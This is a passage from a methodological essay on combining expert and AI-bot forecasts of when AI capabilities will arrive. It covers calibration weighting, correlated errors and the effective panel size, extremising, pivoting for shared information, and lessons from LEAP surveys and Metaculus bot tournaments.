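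Another objection is that weighting by calibration can favour the less useful forecaster. Nane and Cooke describe two weather forecasters who give rain probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, using each probability on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains on 1% of days, and when the second gives one above 50%, it rains on 99%. The second forecaster's Brier score is about half the first's (lower is better). Nane and Cooke see this as a reason not to judge experts by Brier scores, since the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong. But most people planning a picnic would rather listen to the second forecaster, and an organiser with 1,000 past forecasts could easily correct the probabilities. Weighting by calibration makes more sense when there are too few outcomes to correct anyone.

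Cooke's data are strong evidence that experts differ in calibration, but they don't by themselves show that weighting experts improves new forecasts. To show that, the organiser has to test the combined forecast on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Nane and Cooke find that weights based on a version of the CRPS are competitive with Cooke's on calibration and typical error, so the exact formula may not matter much. Because Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the analysis, tests by other researchers are especially valuable.

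Weighting forecasters differently can't correct an error they all share. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Nane and Cooke measured where each outcome fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained 2%. The experts had mostly missed the same questions in the same direction.

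In the frost study by Cunen and colleagues, fitted weights improved the linear pool's score by 3% over equal weights. Fitting weights for a panel with dozens of members and 20 correlated AI outcomes means estimating far more weights from less information. Until the panel has a longer record, equal weights are the safer choice, perhaps after removing people who clearly misunderstood the questions.

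### What experts believe and what will happen

The linear pool has a literal meaning that the other rules lack. It is the distribution of a date drawn by picking a panelist at random and then sampling from that person's distribution. The pool's 39% for year 3 is therefore the average of the panelists' probabilities. This is the right number for a report on what experts believe, even if every expert is overconfident.

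An organiser who wants a forecast rather than a summary of opinion can adjust the pooled distribution. If A, B and C are calibrated and know different things, the organiser can justify narrowing it. A beta transformation with α = β = 1.5, for example, lowers the chance of arrival by year 3 from 39% to 36%. If their past dates have been too late, the organiser can also shift the whole curve earlier. The result may be a better forecast, but it no longer describes anyone's opinion, so it would be wrong to publish it as "experts give a 36% chance".

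Murphy and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, warning that their pooled distribution is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine the forecasts. Most of their headline figures are medians, but they report averages for questions where respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, because medians may not add up to 100%.

A description of beliefs should also show how much forecasters disagree, which a single curve hides. Adamczewski's combined curve for tasks and occupations reaches 20% in 2048, but for that year the middle half of respondents' curves runs from 1% to 60%. He recommends shading this range on the graph. Earlier graphs showed a 95% confidence interval around the mean curve. The interval is very narrow because thousands of people answered. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but a reader could easily mistake it for agreement among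 experts.

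## What changes when forecasters share information and errors

Combining forecasts cancels only the errors that differ between forecasters. If everyone on a panel gives a date that is too late because nobody foresees a new training method, the average date will be too late as well. A panel's size is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy unless we also know how much its members' errors have in common.

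### Three meanings of independence

Calling forecasters "independent" can mean that they answered without seeing each other's forecasts, that they have different information, or that their errors are uncorrelated. Errors are uncorrelated if one forecaster's date being too late doesn't make it more likely that another's is too late.

Forecasters who answer privately may still rely on the same information and make correlated errors. Two researchers who have never met may both base their dates on the trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If that trend breaks, both will be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters with different information can also make correlated errors. For example, a chip analyst and a software engineer know different things, but a new training method may surprise them both.

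Murphy and colleagues note that the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgments. An organiser can make people answer privately and try to recruit people who know different things. But the accuracy of the average depends on how correlated their errors are, which nobody can observe until the questions resolve.

### How many forecasters a panel is worth

Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

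(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

The average of m independent forecasters has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of forecasters:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the same formula that reduced 20 correlated AI questions to about three. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Upper limit |
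|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 100 forecasters are about as informative as 3.3 independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low. An organiser with ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.3 would gain more from reducing the correlation to 0.1 than from recruiting another 990 forecasters with the same correlation.

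Correlations this high do occur. In Nane and Cooke's ice-sheet data, differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.5. At that correlation, the 20 experts are about as informative as two independent ones. But part of any shared error comes from chance events that nobody could have foreseen, so even a perfectly designed panel would have some.

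### What the error bars leave out

Suppose 100 people forecast when a capability will arrive, and their median forecasts have a geometric mean of 10 years from now and a standard deviation of 1 in natural log units. The standard error of the mean log time is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2 to 12.2 years. Like the narrow band around the mean curve in the AI Impacts surveys, this interval shows uncertainty only about the average opinion.

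The interval for the date itself is much wider if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The spread between people then reflects only the part of the error that they don't share, so σ²(1 − r) = 1 and σ² is about 1.43. The error of the average has a variance of

1.43 × [0.3 + 0.7/100] ≈ 0.44.

Its standard deviation is 0.66, and the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 37 years. The interval would hardly be narrower with a million respondents.

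One survey can't show which interval is right, because an error that everyone shares adds nothing to the spread of the answers. An organiser can estimate r only from past questions with known outcomes. Until there are enough of those, the organiser should label the narrow interval as uncertainty about average opinion rather than as a range for the date.

### When a group should be more confident than its members

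Shared errors are a reason to trust a panel less than its size suggests. But if panelists hold different information, their combined forecast should be more confident than the average of their individual forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. A coin is picked at random and flipped, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so an observer should assign a probability of 2/3 to the coin being two-headed.

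Suppose two people each report 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw two different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the best combined forecast is 4/5. The reports are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

Moving a combined probability further from 50% is called *extremising*. The usual formula is

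t = pᵃ/[pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

which raises the odds to the power a. In the coin example, a = 2 turns 2/3 into 4/5, which is right for two different flips and wrong for a single one.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two explanations for why average forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose evidence supports 99% can't report much more than that by mistake but can easily report much less, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This affects the mean but not the median.

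The other explanation, which affects both, is that sensible forecasters know they are missing information and so keep their forecasts closer to 50%. In the model by Baron and colleagues, each person multiplies the logarithm of the odds by some number c below 1, and the organiser can undo this by setting a = 1/c. Each person may be calibrated given what they know, but the group knows more than any of its members. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because people's original forecasts were much too extreme.

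### How much to extremise

Satopää and colleagues derive the right amount from how much information people share. In their model, each of n forecasters sees a fraction δ of all the evidence, and any two of them have a fraction λ of what they see in common. The organiser converts each probability to a *probit*, the point on the standard normal curve with that much probability below it, averages the probits and multiplies the result by

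γ√(1 − δ)/√(1 − δγ), where γ = n/[1 + (n − 1)λ].

Here γ has the same form as the effective number, with shared information in place of correlated errors. Suppose ten people each see a tenth of the evidence and their combined forecast is 60%. If they share 30% of what they know, the multiplier is 3.0 and raises the forecast to 78%. If they share 90%, the multiplier is 1.1 and raises it only to 61%.

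Satopää and colleagues tested the method on 44 superforecasters who predicted 123 geopolitical events. The average probability had a Brier score of 0.132, averaging the probits gave 0.128, and their formula gave 0.123. They estimated δ and λ separately for each event from the forecasts alone, treating forecasts far from 50% as a sign of knowledge and similar forecasts as a sign of shared information. This approach needs no past outcomes, but it assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. A panel of overconfident experts would look well informed, and the formula could make their forecasts even more extreme.

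Forecasts from teams of superforecasters needed little or no extremising, which fits the theory, because the members know a lot and share most of it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) draws the same conclusion for forecasts of quantities, which need little extremising when the forecasters collaborate closely and a lot when their sources are very different.

Choosing the exponent also lets the organiser influence the result, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites this extra degree of freedom as a reason for scepticism. An organiser who wants to extremise should therefore fix the exponent before seeing the forecasts and also publish the unadjusted aggregate.

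### Extremising dates

The geometric mean of A's, B's and C's odds gives a 35% probability of arrival by year 3. Squaring the odds lowers this to 23%. The event happened in year 3, so squaring worsens the Brier score from 0.42 to 0.59.

Applying the same formula at every date narrows the whole distribution:

| Combined forecast | By year 1 | By year 3 | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
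| Geometric mean of odds | 7% | 35% | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| With the odds squared | 0.6% | 23% | 3.1 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

Extremising leaves the median at 4.3 years, so it can't correct a panel whose dates are all too late. It also lowers that panel's probability of early arrival, which was already too low. Cutting the one-year probability from 7% to 0.6% could be a serious mistake for an agency that needs to prepare for early arrival.

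Using this formula for dates has a deeper problem. The formula moves probabilities away from 50%, which makes sense if people would say 50% when they know nothing, as in the coin example. But nobody starts from 50% for every date. Suppose similar capabilities arrive within three years only 10% of the time, and two people with entirely different evidence both say 35%. Each person's evidence raises the probability from 10% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.8. The combined forecast should therefore be 72%, but squaring the odds would give 22%.

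Extremising away from the starting expectation is therefore better than extremising away from 50%. Suppose people with no special evidence would expect a capability in 10 years, and two people with different evidence both say 5 years. If each person's evidence deserves as much weight as the starting expectation, the combined estimate in log time is about 4 years, earlier than either of them said. But the organiser has to know the starting expectation and how much the evidence overlaps, and for AI dates both are mostly guesses.

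### Correcting for what everyone knows

Averaging forecasts also gives too much weight to information that everyone shares. Suppose 100 panelists have all read a report that points to 10 years. Each also has one piece of private evidence that is as reliable as the report, and these pieces point to 4 years on average. Each panelist sensibly weights the two equally, so the average forecast is 7 years. Someone with all the evidence would treat the report as one piece among 101 and forecast about 4 years.

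Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each person for an estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. In the example, panelists know that the others have also read the report, and each expects the others' private evidence to agree with their own estimate. Someone who estimates 7 years therefore predicts an average of 8.5 years, halfway between 7 and 10. In the simplest version, *minimal pivoting*, the organiser moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the difference between them. The result is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 years, which removes half of the error.

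The organiser can do better by inferring from the answers how much weight people give to the report. In this example, two people whose own estimates differ by 2 years make predictions that differ by 1 year, so each gives half the weight to private evidence. The organiser can use that weight to recover the 4 years. Real answers would be much noisier, and not everyone gives the report the same weight. For panels without past data, *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction than minimal pivoting.

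In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley reports three experiments, one controlled and two on real-world questions. The data suggest that minimal pivoting can be significantly more accurate than the crowd's average. When people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads, Palley and Soll found that the method worked best for coins with a rate close to 50% and less well for those near 0% or 100%.

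An organiser who already asks panelists to predict each other's answers can try pivoting without asking any more questions. For dates, pivoting works best in log time, because subtracting years can give a date in the past. The method can correct only for information that people know they share. If all panelists make the same mistake and expect the others to make it too, their estimates and predictions agree, and pivoting changes nothing. Scores based on predicting another group's forecast have the same weakness.

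### One surprise can move many dates

Forecasting questions can depend on each other, just as forecasters can. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of questions asked in 2023 about US politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the 2024 election. A forecaster who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly has about an even chance of an excellent score, and is more likely to top the leaderboard than one who gives calibrated answers.

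A new training method could play the same role in questions about AI. Suppose 20 capabilities each have a 90% chance of arriving within two years if the method works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and the method has an even chance of working. These are the expected Brier scores:

| Forecast on all 20 questions | If the method works | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the honest forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
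| 90%, assuming that it works | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The forecaster who says 90% does much worse on average, but half the time beats the honest forecaster by a wide margin on 20 questions. The honest forecaster will also look badly calibrated, because either about 18 or about 2 of the events will happen when the forecasts implied 10. These 20 questions provide little more evidence about either forecaster than one question would, so a correction factor estimated from them would mostly reflect a single surprise.

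When there are many questions, even a small correlation between them can make an average score much less certain. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of AI forecasting bots with its professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average score was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where a negative score means they did worse than the professionals. The usual formula for such an interval treats the questions as independent. If the average correlation between them were just 0.02, the 99 questions would provide only as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would be 1.7 times as wide. The tournament covered subjects from elections to sport, which keeps the correlation lower than it would be in a set of questions only about AI.

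### Counting groups instead of questions

A simple way to allow for dependence between errors is to group questions that a single surprise could affect, average the errors within each group, and treat each group as one observation.

Suppose 24 date questions have all resolved, four in each of six fields. Each question's error is the logarithm of the actual waiting time divided by the forecast waiting time, so it is negative when the capability arrived earlier than forecast. The errors average −0.9 for language, −0.7 for coding, −0.8 for mathematics, −0.1 for images, 0.1 for games and 0.3 for robotics, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each field.

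| What counts as one observation | Correction factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 24 questions | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Each of six fields | 0.70 | 0.41 to 1.21 |
| Each of four groups, with language, coding and mathematics merged | 0.88 | 0.41 to 1.89 |

The panel's dates look almost certain to be too late when we count every question separately, but this becomes uncertain when we count each field once. Better language models could explain the early arrivals in language, coding and mathematics, so it is reasonable to merge those three fields, which removes most of the apparent bias.

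The same grouping works for calibration. The organiser can calculate, for each group, the share of events that came before the 25% date and see how much that share varies between groups. If the fit includes questions that are still open, the organiser can leave out one group at a time and refit. A correction that depends on a single group will change a lot when that group is left out.

Choosing the groups takes judgment. Fields aren't always the right unit, because a surge in computing power could affect every field in the same year. An organiser should choose the groups before looking at the errors, and show how the result changes under a coarser grouping.

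### Private answers before discussion

Estimize is a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tracked how much public information its users viewed before forecasting. The more they viewed, the less weight they gave to their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less accurate because less private information went into it. Experiments that restricted what some users could see confirmed that the average was more accurate when users forecast more independently.

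Suppose people forecast one after another, and everyone after the first reports the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the forecasts reported so far. In a group of ten, the first person's estimate makes up 35% of the final average instead of 10%. In a group of 100, it makes up 11% instead of 1%.

Working together can still help forecasters. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised experiment, teams did better than people working alone. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues) gives five reasons for the project's success, including teamwork and separate teams for the best forecasters. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasts from the project with prices in a prediction market. The market beat the simple average of the forecasts, but the teams' forecasts beat the market once the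 researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters and recalibrated the result. This comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the statistical adjustments.

Discussion helps most when people share information the others don't have, but groups are often bad at this. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, describe a large body of research on how small groups tend to focus on information their members already share.

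An organiser can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by collecting each person's forecast and reasons privately, then sharing the reasons, letting people discuss them and collecting a second private forecast. Both rounds are worth keeping and scoring, because if discussion makes the forecasts more alike but no more accurate, people are probably copying each other. Second-round forecasts also need less extremising, because the forecasters now share more of the information.

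LEAP collects answers individually, but panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's once the institute publishes results. LEAP plans to start repeating its questions in its second year, so the later answers may be less independent than the first ones. If panelists agree more over the years, the cause could be better evidence or having read the earlier reports.

### Whom to invite

People asked for referrals often recommend colleagues who read the same things they do. LEAP invited 172 people on the recommendation of others it had already invited. It required them to meet the criteria of another sampling category or to have enough academic citations. This requirement excluded only seven of those who enrolled. It screens for expertise, but not for whether the new panelists know anything the others don't.

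People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that includes many people concerned about AI risk, made up 28% of LEAP's respondents but only 14% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues gave them less weight to match their share of invitations and found no meaningful change in the overall results.

This check is useful but not very sensitive. Reducing a group's share from 28% to 14% changes the average by only 14% of the gap between that group and everyone else. If the group gives an event a 40% chance and the others give it 20%, the average falls from 25.6% to 22.8%. The check therefore shows that the headline results don't depend much on this group's share, but the group's views may still be quite different from everyone else's. Reweighting also can't show whether panelists from different groups make the same errors.

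Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Giving more weight to those who responded corrects the group's share, but it can't add the knowledge of those who didn't.

Recruiting from different professions may add less variety than expected. Forecasts from LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts differed only slightly, and the differences were rarely significant. These groups may agree because the evidence is clear, or because they rely on the same evidence. An organiser could learn more by asking panelists to name the two or three sources that most influenced each forecast, then checking whether people who named the same sources later made similar errors.

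A survey can also create a shared error. LEAP's background data save panelists time and prevent careless mistakes, but the baseline they included for AI-assisted work hours was probably too low, so all panelists started from the same low figure. A simple precaution is to show some panelists a second estimate, or to give a range where the data are uncertain.

### When everyone consults the same model

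AI models are becoming another source that forecasters share. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. This probably makes each of them more accurate, but it may also make their errors more similar.

Suppose 50 panelists have an error correlation of 0.2, which makes them equivalent to 4.6 independent forecasters. If they all start using the same model and the correlation rises to 0.5, they are equivalent to only 2.0. The panel's average then improves only if the model reduces each person's error variance by more than 58%. A smaller reduction would make the average less accurate even though each panelist had improved.

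Models can also copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that people had been betting on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and explaining their reasoning online, since May 2023. A model with access to those pages can repeat the human forecast. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and market prices as a sign of copying. If a model has copied the market, its agreement with the market gives a panelist no independent evidence.

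Combining many similar forecasters can produce worse scores than combining a few, as happened with the bots in Metaculus' tournaments. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against ten professional forecasters, a difference far too small to be significant, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

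Weak forecasters wouldn't hurt the average this much if their errors were independent and averaged zero. Suppose the ten best bots each have an error variance of 1 and the other 264 each have a variance of 4. The error variance would then be 0.1 for the average of the ten and about 0.014 for the average of all 274. In fact, the average of the ten did better, which suggests that many of the weaker bots made the same errors. One developer allowed for this by including xAI's Grok model in his bot specifically because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models. His bot finished 11th, the highest place for an open-source entry.

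The bots are a warning for human panels, but they don't show how much AI tools have already increased the correlation between people's errors. Nobody seems to have measured this for forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive. An organiser could do so by randomly assigning half of the panel to make their first forecasts without AI tools, then comparing how correlated the errors are in each half once the questions resolve. Until then, organisers can collect a private forecast from each panelist before they consult any models or published forecasts, and ask which ones they used. An organiser who wants a model's forecast can run the model once and count its answer as one more panelist's.
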